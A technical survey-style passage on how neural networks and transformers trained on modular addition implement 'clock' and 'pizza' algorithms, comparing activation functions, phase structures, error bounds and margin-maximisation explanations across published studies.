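The angle u contains only half of the sum that the network needs. Squaring doubles it, because cos² u = ½ + ½cos 2u. ReLU doubles it as well, but adds other waves:

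ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + ½cos u + (2/(3π))cos 2u − (2/(15π))cos 4u + …

The terms after cos u all come from |cos u|/2 and have even multiples of u. The unit's output list, cos(w_k c + 2φ), then multiplies every term and splits each wave in two, with these leftover phases:

| Term | Height | Leftover phases |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.318 | 2φ |
| cos u | 0.5 | −φ and 3φ |
| cos 2u | 0.212 | 0 and 4φ |
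| cos 4u | −0.042 | 2φ and 6φ |
| cos 6u | 0.018 | 4φ and 8φ |

Only one wave, which comes from the cos 2u term, has no leftover phase. It equals cos(w_k(a+b−c)) up to a constant factor. The other waves, including both from the large cos u term, cancel because their phases are evenly spread.

As in the pizza algorithm, doubling the angle removes the sign of the factor 2 cos(w_k(a−b)/2), so the factor only scales the doubled wave. The wave's height is proportional to |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, the pizza algorithm's distance factor.

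### Changing the activation function after training

If only the even part matters, a trained network should still work when another function with an even part replaces ReLU. He and colleagues tried eight replacements in their network for p = 23, without retraining it. The results for squaring, the absolute value and a straight line came up earlier; the full set is:

| Replacement for ReLU | Accuracy | Loss |
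|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 100% | 0.00003 |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 100% | 0.00065 |
| log(1 + e²ˣ) | 100% | 0.0012 |
| x | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.891 |

The network fails with x and x³, which are both odd functions. Since x³ is curved, curvature alone is not enough. The loss is higher than the 3.14 that a network would get by giving all 23 answers the same probability. The network works with eˣ and log(1 + e²ˣ), which, like ReLU, are neither odd nor even.

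Liu and Lu ran a similar test for p = 113 on networks they had trained with some wrong labels. They replaced ReLU with either squaring or reverse ReLU, which outputs −x when the total x is negative and zero when it is positive. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed the same or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong labels.

Reverse ReLU is an especially direct test because it equals |x|/2 − x/2, which keeps ReLU's even half, |x|/2, and changes only the sign of the linear half. After this change the networks could still add, but their memory of wrong labels got worse, so memorisation must depend partly on the linear half.

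The argument also explains why Swaroop's tanh networks failed once ideal waves replaced their weights. Tanh is odd, and the procedure set all biases to zero, so the contributions of units with opposite phases cancelled completely.

Biases could explain why the trained tanh networks work, because tanh(x + b) does have an even part. Near x = 0, it curves downwards if b is positive and upwards if b is negative. Units with a positive bias, but not those with a negative bias, would then need output lists half a turn away from φ1 + φ2. This conjecture would account for the two groups of units that Swaroop found. It also fits with an experiment in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that used networks without biases. The tanh networks did badly on held-out pairs, whereas those with squared or ReLU units did well.

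### Hidden units as rectangles under a curve

The series describes the case where the phases are spread perfectly evenly. A trained network has a limited number of units at irregular phases, so one also has to show that its sum is close enough to the ideal. Earlier work had checked the layer only by listing its outputs, and Yip and colleagues set a stricter test.

The goal was to bound the layer's error on all inputs without running it on each one, using a number of steps at most proportional to the number of weights. This is only possible if one has found some regularity in the weights that makes it unnecessary to check individual inputs.

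Their main network is a transformer with constant attention, 512 ReLU units and p = 59. It uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most units, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in the total before ReLU, and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Apart from the distance factor, the units of frequency k therefore contribute a weighted sum of

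ReLU(cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(w_k c + 2φ)

with a different φ for each unit. Yip and colleagues read this sum as a numerical approximation to an integral over φ. Each unit corresponds to a rectangle. The expression above gives its height, and the size of the unit's weights gives its width. With more and more units, the total area of the rectangles approaches the area under the curve, which is

∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a+b−c))

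where φ runs over a full circle, from −π to π. The series gives the same value. The wave without a leftover phase has height ½ · 2/(3π), and multiplying by the length of the interval, 2π, gives ⅔.

A sum over a few units is already close to the exact integral. When a+b and c are both 0, the curve is ReLU(cos φ) · cos 2φ. Five equal units at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees sample it at heights of 1, −0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. Each rectangle is 2π/5 wide, so the total area is 0.628, about 6% below the exact ⅔. Nine evenly spaced units give 0.656, which is 1.6% too low.

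The sum of five squared units at the same phases would reproduce the corresponding integral exactly, because squaring produces only a constant and one wave. ReLU's series has infinitely many waves, and a sum over a finite set of evenly spaced phases always leaves some of the higher ones uncancelled. With four units, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the sum for an angle t reduces to |cos t| − |sin t|, the rough approximation to cos 2t given in the account of the pizza algorithm.

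The phases in the trained network are far less regular than in these examples. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 units, and a standard deviation of 0.049, which makes them about as uneven as gaps between random phases. But with random phases and equal weights, a group of this size would typically approximate the integral with an error of around 30%, whereas Yip and colleagues measured an error of only 5%.

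The error can be small even when the phases are unevenly spaced, because the cancellation only requires low multiples of the phases, such as 2φ and 4φ, to average out. Units with larger weights can make up for gaps. Training evidently coordinates the units much better than chance would, as Gromov had suggested for squared units.

### How tight the bounds are

Yip and colleagues bound the error for the absolute-value half of ReLU. The linear half integrates to zero, so an error relative to the size of its integral would be meaningless. The linear half is also easy to describe completely, since its effect on the logits is the sum of a function of *a* and a function of *b*.

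Within a rectangle, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most the curve's steepest slope times the distance from the unit's phase. The slope of the absolute-value curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so adding up the worst case for every rectangle gives a bound that holds for all inputs and all candidate answers. Yip and colleagues add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phase. Because the curve repeats every half turn, they also lay one half of the circle over the other and work with narrower rectangles.

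The table gives the results as fractions of the integral's average size. The measured errors come from trying every input.

| Frequency | Measured error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 would be uninformative, because replacing the layer's output with zero would do as well. All four bounds are below 1, so the integral captures something about the weights that holds for every input. However, the bounds are 11 to 16 times as large as the measured errors. The calculation assumes that every rectangle is wrong by the maximum amount and that no errors cancel. In the real sum, overestimates often lie next to underestimates and offset them. Yip and colleagues did not find a way to account for this with little computation.

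The result is weaker for ReLU as a whole. The integral has an average size of 0.42, and the bounds are 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34. At frequency 12 the bound is larger than the integral, so it guarantees nothing. None of these bounds proves that the network answers correctly. That would take a bound on the logits with no terms left out, which Yip and colleagues leave to future work. The small measured errors are better evidence than the bounds that the layer approximates the integral, but the bounds show how much of the approximation one can establish from the weights alone.

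In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency, leaving aside units whose largest component was a constant. They calculated bounds for these 100 networks, which had 358 groups of units that shared a frequency. In 82% of the groups, all the measured errors were below 0.1. The median bound in those groups was 0.40, a little under half the average integral of 0.85.

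The weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which make these transformers' logits look like a clock's, also keep the linear half from vanishing completely. Their phase is about 2φ + 180 degrees, so they match the frequency and phase of the output list, apart from a minus sign, and pass through the linear half without cancelling. Yip and colleagues also worked out the integral with both waves inside the same ReLU and still got cos(w_k(a+b−c)), multiplied by a factor that depends only on a−b.

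### Putting the derived weights into a ReLU network

The analysis above starts from trained weights. Gromov's derived weights also work with ReLU at greater width, though his only evidence is a plot of accuracy against width. With GELU, they need a very large width.

GELU has the same linear half as ReLU, but its even half is nearly flat around zero. For small totals, its doubled wave is therefore weaker, while the unwanted linear part is just as large. This probably explains the extra width.

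Swaroop later measured the cost of using ReLU for p = 97, again with random phases:

| Hidden units | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 192 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.87% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

A ReLU network needs a little over three times as many units as a network of squared units for similar accuracy. Swaroop's calculation of signal and noise gives nearly the same figure. On average, a ReLU unit adds 0.135 to the right answer's logit, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.28. For a squared unit the ratio is about 0.49. Averaging over N units improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so a ReLU network needs about (0.49/0.28)² ≈ 3 times the width to match the squared network's ratio.

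Just over half of the ReLU unit's variance comes from its linear part, which adds nothing to the signal. Random phases cancel this part only approximately. Pairs of units with opposite phases would cancel it exactly, so a trained network with well-spread phases has an advantage over Gromov's network, which uses random phases.

Proofs for ReLU came later. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a two-layer ReLU network whose embedding weights resemble those of the pizza algorithm. In March 2026, Swaroop proved that a ReLU network with Gromov's own weights becomes perfectly accurate as its width grows without limit. Later that year, Wang and colleagues proved a version that also bounds the chance of an error at finite width. Their proposition covers any odd prime p and any choice of nonzero frequencies.

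The proof begins with the average contribution of one unit to the logit of candidate c, which is

(4/(3π²)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

There is no distance factor here, because the independent phases average it out. The average is highest at the right answer, where it equals 0.135, the figure that Swaroop also found. For every wrong answer it is lower by at least

Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

It remains to show that the actual logits stay close enough to their averages. Each unit's contribution lies between −2 and 2, so a standard inequality for sums of independent bounded quantities applies. For a given pair (a, b), the probability that a network with N units gets the answer wrong is at most

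2p · exp(−NΔ²/72)

This bound goes to zero as N grows, which proves that random-phase waves are sufficient under ReLU. But it greatly overestimates the width a network needs. For p = 97, the bound drops below 1 only at about 4.7 billion units, whereas Swaroop's networks were nearly perfect with 512. Most of the excess comes from allowing any choice of frequencies, including the same one for every unit. If every unit has the same frequency, the best wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. With the frequencies spread evenly, the same argument would give a width of about 20,000 units.

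## Which algorithm does the derived solution implement, and are clock and pizza really two?

The distance factor can appear or disappear without any change to a network's attention. A ReLU layer has the pizza's distance factor, |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, when its two inputs share their phases, and the factor averages out when the phases are independent. Squared units behave the same way. Gromov gave each input its own phases, so his derived solution has the clock's logits. With one shared list of phases, the same units give logits like the pizza's.

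### One formula for both cases

Take a squared unit that satisfies the phase condition φ3 = φ1 + φ2, and let δ be the difference between its input phases, φ1 − φ2. Its two input waves add up to a product:

cos(w_k a + φ1) + cos(w_k b + φ2) = 2 cos((w_k(a−b) + δ)/2) · cos((w_k(a+b) + φ3)/2)

Squaring doubles the angle in the second cosine. Multiplying by the output weight cos(w_k c + φ3) then gives the unit's contribution to the logit of c:

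cos²((w_k(a−b) + δ)/2) · [cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + 2cos(w_k c + φ3) + cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 2φ3)]

He and colleagues published this formula for δ = 0. The version with δ and the averages below extend the same algebra and are not in their paper.

The last two terms in the brackets cancel across units if φ3 spreads evenly round the circle. The first term remains, and its height depends on δ:

- If the inputs share their phases, δ is 0 in every unit. The units add up to a multiple of cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the pizza formula with its distance factor squared.
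- If the phases are independent, δ takes all values equally often and cos² averages ½. The average contribution is ½cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula.

Squaring makes the pizza's weakness worse. For p = 59, the distance factor of the worst pairs falls from 0.027 to 0.0007.

Even in Gromov's solution, every single unit has a blind spot, a distance at which it contributes nothing. Changing δ moves the blind spot to a different distance. In the exact solution with nine units per frequency, δ is 0, 120 or 240 degrees. The table shows the factor cos²((w_k(a−b) + δ)/2) for the four pairs on the twelve-hour dial whose answer is 8:

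| Pair | δ = 0° | δ = 120° | δ = 240° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first column shows what a network with shared phases would have. Such a network cannot add 1 and 7, but units with the other two values of δ make this possible. Tian's solution with six units per frequency needs only two values of δ, 0 and 180 degrees, because cos² and sin² of the same angle add up to 1.

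ReLU units follow the same pattern, with |cos| in place of cos². The average of |cos| over a full circle is 2/π. Multiplying this average by 2/(3π), the height of a ReLU unit's wave in a+b−c before averaging, gives the constant 4/(3π²) in the proof by Wang and colleagues.

The formula also connects the distance factor to the table of nine waves. Since cos² of an angle is ½ plus half the cosine of twice that angle, the first term equals half the wave in a+b−c plus a quarter of each of the waves in 2a−c and 2b−c. A squared unit's distance factor therefore consists of the last two waves, and it disappears when they cancel.

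Gromov's solution also resembles the clock in its gradients. The resemblance appears when the points for a and b can move anywhere in the plane, not just around the circle. With independent phases, the squares of each input's coordinates cancel, leaving only products of one coordinate of a with one of b, combined as in the clock formula. If the phases are shared instead, the logits depend only on the sum of the two points, so the gradients for a and b are identical, as in the pizza. However, Gromov's solution computes the clock's logits differently from a network that uses attention. Each unit first adds its inputs, as in the pizza, and then multiplies them by squaring the total.

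Trained networks with separate weights for a and b can come close to this arrangement. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each unit in such networks has a single frequency across all three of its lists. McCracken and colleagues plotted both input phases for a group of 14 units with the same frequency, and the points formed an even grid, much like the exact solution's. They saw such grids in only about half of their cases and could not explain the more irregular ones.

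### False peaks when the inputs share their phases

He and colleagues proved what the shared-phase units add up to when the network uses every frequency. They assume that each frequency has the same number of units and that all units contribute waves of the same height. The phases must also balance. For each frequency, the sum of exp(iιφ) over its units has to be zero for ι = 2 and for ι = 4. Here exp(iιφ) is the point on the unit circle at angle ιφ, so the condition means that the doubled phases average out, and the quadrupled ones too. (The published definition has the sum inside the exponential by mistake, and an exponential can never be zero.)

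The condition for ι = 2 removes the wave in c alone, and the condition for ι = 4 removes the wave in a+b+c. What remains, apart from a positive scale, is

logit(c) = −1 + (p/2)·[c = a+b] + (p/4)·([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. The result follows from the sum C(s), which is (p−1)/2 when s is a multiple of p and −½ otherwise. The logit contains C three times, once for the right answer and, at half the height, once each for the waves in 2a−c and 2b−c.

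For p = 7, a = 1 and b = 3, the right answer, 4, scores 2.5. The candidates 2a = 2 and 2b = 6 score 0.75, and the other four score −1. With separate phases and the same scale, the right answer would score 3 and every other candidate −0.5, so sharing the phases halves the margin from 3.5 to 1.75. If a and b are equal, 2a and 2b both equal the right answer, so the two false peaks add to its score. For a = b = 1, the right answer, 2, scores 6 and all the others −1.

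Despite the false peaks, the network can still put nearly all of its output probability on the correct answer. He and colleagues show that the output probabilities differ from a perfect answer by at most p·e^(−margin). This bound shrinks quickly as training scales up the weights.

The correct answer's logit barely depends on a−b in this example, unlike in the usual pizza algorithm. It is 2.5 for every pair with a ≠ b. Each frequency still contributes little at some distances, but the factors cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) add up to the same total for every nonzero distance. The wrong answers' logits do depend on a−b, so measuring only correct logits can mislead. Zhong and colleagues' distance irrelevance would be exactly 0 here, the most pizza-like score possible, only because the correct logit is higher when a = b.

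An experiment by He and colleagues illustrates the balance condition. They built networks of 128 units for p = 23 with all the frequencies, but spread the phases over only part of the circle:

| Range of phases | Loss | Share of the wave in c that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 4.82 | 76% |
| 144° | 0.0020 | 23% |
| 216° | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 16% |
| 288° | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| 360° | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0% |

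The last column is calculated from the balance condition, assuming perfectly even spacing within each range. It explains why a range of 288 degrees did worse than one of 216. The condition involves doubled phases, which cover 1.2 turns in the narrower range and 1.6 in the wider, and the part beyond a whole turn does not cancel.

### Networks between the two ends

Phases need not be either equal or independent. Suppose the values of δ cluster symmetrically around zero, and let r be the average of cos δ. For squared units, the distance factor then becomes

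½(1 + r · cos(w_k(a−b)))

With r = 1 this is the squared pizza factor, and with r = 0 it is the clock's constant. At r = 0.5, the wanted wave's height varies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the margin is smaller for opposite pairs than for close ones, but still usable. On this calculation, the clock and the pizza are the ends of a continuous scale.

A network can also move along this scale without changing δ. The accompanying circles that Zhong and colleagues found add a multiple of −cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to the logits. When this term is half the height of the main wave, it cancels the distance dependence of squared units and leaves the clock formula. The logits alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a network avoids blind spots by using different phases or corrects for them afterwards. The transformers of Yip and colleagues corrected for them afterwards, so their logits fitted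 the clock formula although attention was constant.

The original clock, the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, may also contain a correction. Its ReLU units had to do the multiplication for three of its five key frequencies (14, 41 and 42), and adding the inputs symmetrically before ReLU normally produces a distance factor. With the full pizza factor, the wave in a+b would account for 81% of the variance in each of the ten key sums, but Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98%.

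A correction could also account for the unexplained sixth frequency in the embedding, 31. Twice 41 is 82, and frequencies 82 and 31 have the same cosine modulo 113, so an accompanying circle for key frequency 41 would appear at frequency 31. Hidden units could carry it as a weaker second wave, as they did in the networks of Yip and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, since about one in ten of the other frequencies is double a key frequency. A correction would still leave frequencies 14 and 42 unexplained. Nanda and colleagues published before anyone had described accompanying circles, so they had no reason to test for one.

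### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that all these networks run the same algorithm when described at a more abstract level. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The original theorem concerns remainders. If a modulus is a product of factors that have no common divisor except 1 , such as 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders for those factors identify every number below the modulus. Suppose a number leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists and below 91. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor of the modulus.

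Some waves are exactly constant on each coset. For modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18. The output of a ReLU unit built on this wave depends only on the remainder after division by 6.

The number 67 is prime, so it has no such cosets. A wave of frequency 11 now repeats every 6.09 numbers, and its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. McCracken and colleagues call a chain of numbers like this an approximate coset. It contains a starting number and the numbers reached by taking up to a certain number of equal steps in either direction, using the step size that changes the wave least from one member to the next.

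*Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* describes hidden units in similar terms. For example, a unit might be active when *a* has a remainder of about 1 after division by 5 and *b* has a remainder of about 2. It then supports answers with a remainder of about 3.

In the algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose, each group of units with the same frequency raises the logits of an approximate coset around the right answer. Different frequencies raise the logits of different wrong answers, and only the right answer's logit is raised by all of them. In the transformer for p = 113, for example, frequency 14 raises the logit of a candidate 8 away from the right answer, but frequency 35 does not. McCracken and colleagues argue that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

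The central unit in this account is essentially Gromov's, with ReLU instead of squaring. McCracken and colleagues say they generalised it from the models of Gromov and of Morwani and colleagues to cover networks with trained embeddings.

They tested it on plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, training ten networks for every combination of learning rate and weight decay. In plain networks, they could usually replace the totals in every layer with fitted sums of waves in a and b without losing accuracy. In transformers, this worked well for the first hidden layer, but later layers also needed waves in a+b.

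These fits are good evidence that the same kind of hidden unit occurs in many architectures. The approximate cosets add less, because once we know that a ReLU unit receives a wave, calling its active region an approximate coset does not narrow down what the network does. For a prime modulus, any wave of nonzero frequency is positive on one unbroken chain of equal steps containing about half of the numbers. With modulus 67 and frequency 11, the chain has 33 members. The definition of an approximate coset allows chains of any length, so every such wave is positive on one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem.

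The resemblance to the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. Even an exact remainder after division by 7 leaves 13 candidates below 91. But for a prime modulus, a single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, and further frequencies only widen the margin. The network also adds up graded scores, whereas the theorem rules candidates out.

McCracken and colleagues got different results on exact cosets for two moduli. For modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that match exact cosets, which the researchers count as strong evidence for their account. For modulus 91, they found no such preference in plain networks across 100,000 random starts, and they say this result led them to define approximate cosets. Because their account accommodates both outcomes, neither supports it much.

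### Discs and tori

In a December 2025 paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, largely the same group, argue more specifically that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, through representations of equivalent shape. They analyze all hidden units of the same frequency together, studying the summed input each unit passes to ReLU.

Each pair (a, b) gives one list of totals, with one number per unit. If the units have the form that Gromov derived, these lists have a simple structure that depends on the phases:

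- If each unit has the same phase for both inputs, two numbers determine all the totals: cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b). They are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the pairs fill a disc.
- If the two phases are independent, the totals depend on four numbers, the cosine and sine for a and the cosine and sine for b. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circular direction for a and one for b.

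Adding the two cosines and the two sines maps the torus to the pizza disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore describe the disc as a linear projection of the torus and treat the two as members of the same family.

This projection, though, loses the information that matters for the distance factor. On the dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are three separate points on the torus, but all of them land on the centre of the disc, so no later layer can recover their different answers from that frequency alone. The torus and the disc also differ topologically, since the torus has two independent loops and encloses a hollow, while the disc has neither.

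The clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it would need a circle at this stage, on which all pairs with the same sum share a point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that this does not occur naturally in practice. Their theorem excludes such a circle by assumption, because it covers only units whose totals are a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Whether trained transformers have such units is an empirical question.

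The most direct evidence comes from Model A and Model B, the two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In one group of units from each, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. The points filled a disc in both networks, including Model B, the supposed clock. The variance alone could not distinguish a disc from a clock's circle, which also needs only two components. In a plain network that concatenates the two embeddings, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

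Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four types for p = 59: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, plain networks that add the embeddings, and plain networks that concatenate them. For each hidden unit, they found the pair (a, b) that activates it most. If the unit's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. They compared the types by maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two sets of measurements have the same distribution and larger when one can easily tell them apart:

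| Measurement | Constant vs ordinary attention | Constant attention vs plain adding | Ordinary attention vs plain concatenating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair that activates a unit most | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.172 |
| Distance of that pair from the line a = b | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.570 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.273 | 1.236 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 0.753 | 1.099 |

In the first two rows, which concern the hidden units, the two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to the plain networks. Most units in both kinds of transformer have nearly equal phases. In the third row, which concerns the whole network, the transformers differ considerably. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label 0.775 a very strong difference in their table, but in the text they describe the two kinds of transformer as very close under all metrics. All the differences in the table are statistically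 significant.

The statistic measures how reliably one can tell two groups apart, not how differently they compute. For example, constant attention comes out far from plain adding on gradient symmetricity, although both essentially add two embeddings. The training settings also differ. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, while the penalty on weights here was 0.000025 for ordinary attention and 0.000001 for constant attention. The two studies apply the penalty differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but these networks may not be typical of the ones in which they found clocks.

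Attention still does some multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with ordinary attention, some first-layer units receive a wave in a+b as well as the waves in a and b. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every unit such a wave. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe both architectures as containing both motifs, with pizza units in the first layer and clock interactions in later layers and the logits.

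That summary also contrasts their simple waves with the quadratic formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to hidden units. Much of the difference comes from where each group measured. Nanda and colleagues fitted the outputs after ReLU, which contain products of waves even when the totals before ReLU do not.

### Whether the distinction survives

The two unifying accounts work at different levels. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out their algorithm. In an appendix, they place it at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes what problem a system solves, rather than the algorithmic level, which describes how. On that description, clock and pizza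 circuits could share an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and still use different algorithms, so whether they are really two remains open.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all four types of network approximate one map from the torus to the circle, which takes the cosines and sines of two angles to the cosine and sine of their sum. Their argument has a similar difficulty. This map is modular addition written in coordinates, so any network that solves the task with waves has to approximate it. Networks that approximate it can still differ in the steps they take and in the inputs they handle badly.

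The geometric results show that in both kinds of transformer, and in plain networks that add, the units of one frequency respond most strongly when a is close to b. In plain networks that concatenate, the response is nearly the same at every distance. Trained networks therefore do differ in the distance factor, but the main divide in these experiments is between networks with shared phases and those with separate phases, and both kinds of transformer have shared phases.

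Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance only detect whether a unit's two phases differ. The calculation with δ supports this for plain networks of squared units, where the phases determine both properties. But phases do not fully explain why Model B's gradient symmetricity was 33%, against 99% for Model A. If Model B only added the two embeddings and passed the sum through ReLU, its gradients would be nearly symmetric, even with an accompanying circle. The asymmetry most likely comes from its attention weights, which vary with the inputs. Model B can therefore have a pizza-like disc in its hidden layer and still use attention to do part of the clock's multiplication.

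"Clock" and "pizza" are therefore useful names for what a group of units contributes to the logits, but not for types of transformer. At a single frequency, a pizza without correction fails on nearly opposite pairs, whereas a clock does not. Gromov's solution is a clock in this sense, and the shared-phase solution of He and colleagues is a pizza, although both consist of the same squared units and neither has attention.

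## Why do some networks use every frequency and others only a handful?

The derived solution and the dissected transformer disagree most plainly on the number of frequencies. Gromov's formulas assign hidden units to all (p−1)/2 of them, which makes 56 for p = 113. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart for the same modulus relied on five. Other trained networks fall on both sides:

| Network | p | Input | Frequencies available | Frequencies used |
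|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, He and colleagues | 23 | One-hot | 11 | 11 |
| Plain networks, Morwani and colleagues | 71 | One-hot | 35 | 35 |
| Transformer, Nanda and colleagues | 113 | Trained embedding | 56 | 5 |
| Recurrent network, Rangamani | 113 | Trained embedding | 56 | 6 |
| Transformer, Yip and colleagues | 59 | Trained embedding | 29 | 4 |
| Model A, Zhong and colleagues | 59 | Trained embedding | 29 | 3, plus 3 weaker ones |

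A shortage of hidden units probably doesn't explain why the transformer used only a handful of frequencies. It had 512 hidden units, and with squared activations, 448 are enough to cover all 56 frequencies at eight units each. The transformer used ReLU, however, so that count may not apply to it.

### The largest margin for a given size of weights

Morwani and colleagues explain the full set of frequencies by margin maximisation. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all cells of the addition table, between the correct answer's logit and the highest incorrect logit. Scaling up the weights enlarges this margin. In a network of squared units, for example, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight, because each unit squares its input weights and multiplies the result by an output weight. Margins should therefore be compared only between networks whose weights have the same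 overall size. The maximum-margin network is the one with the largest margin at that size.

Training tends towards such networks because of how the loss and the weight penalty interact. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, and once every answer is right, most of the remaining loss comes from the smallest margins. Weight decay penalises large weights, but getting larger margins from weights of the same size lowers the loss without raising the penalty. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise loss plus penalty approach the maximum margin. Their theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches this minimum.

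The result also depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm. They compute each hidden unit's length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), cube the lengths, add them up and take the cube root. The output of a unit with a squared activation also grows as the cube of its weights, so many small units can replace one large unit without changing the output or the norm.

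Their theorem covers the complete addition table for any prime p above 2. With at least 4(p−1) squared units and an L2,3 norm of 1, the largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

In every network that reaches this maximum, each active unit's three lists of weights are cosines with the same frequency and amplitude, and their phases satisfy φ1 + φ2 = φ3. Every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 occurs in at least one unit. Gromov had chosen weights of this form and shown that they work, and the theorem shows that no other form does as well by this measure.

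### Why the best network needs every frequency

The smallest margin is hard to maximise directly because it depends on all the units at once. Morwani and colleagues instead start with an average margin. In each cell, they subtract the mean of the wrong logits from the correct logit, then average the results over all cells. This average margin is never below the smallest margin, and it is a sum over hidden units, so they can look for the best single unit.

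Most of a unit's output drops out of this average. The square of u(a) depends on a alone, and as b runs through its values, the right answer takes every value equally often. The same holds for the square of v(b). Only the product of the two lists is left, and in terms of waves the unit's average margin is

p/(2(p−1)) · sum over k of h_u(k) · h_v(k) · h_o(k) · cos(φ1 + φ2 − φ3)

where h_u(k), h_v(k) and h_o(k) are the heights of the frequency-k waves in the unit's three lists, and the phases are those at frequency k.

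Changing a phase doesn't change the size of the weights, so the best unit satisfies the phase condition, which makes the cosine 1. It also has only one frequency, because the product of three heights grows as the cube of the height, while the sum of squared weights grows only as the square. If a unit splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each product is 35% of what a single frequency would give, and the two add up to only 71%.

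This formula is the same for every frequency, so the average margin gives no reason to use more than one. The reason comes from the smallest margin. A network with eight units for each frequency has logits proportional to the sum C(s) introduced earlier, so the right answer's logit exceeds every wrong answer's by the same amount in every cell. Its average and smallest margins are therefore equal, and both are as large as possible.

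Any other network that reaches the maximum margin must also give all the wrong answers the same logit, with a single spike at the right answer. The Fourier transform of a spike contains every nonzero frequency at equal magnitude. Each unit contributes only its own frequency, so if no unit had frequency 14, for example, the logits would lack that frequency. Some wrong answers would then score higher than others, and the highest of them would reduce the margin.

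### Experiments and a competing solution

Morwani and colleagues trained plain networks of 500 hidden units for p = 71, using gradient descent for 40,000 steps. With squared units and a penalty on the L2,3 norm, the margin approached the predicted maximum, which is 0.00046 at norm 1, and a single frequency accounted for nearly the whole input list in almost all units. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty on the sum of squared weights, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the list's squared size. In both networks, the units were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 units for each.

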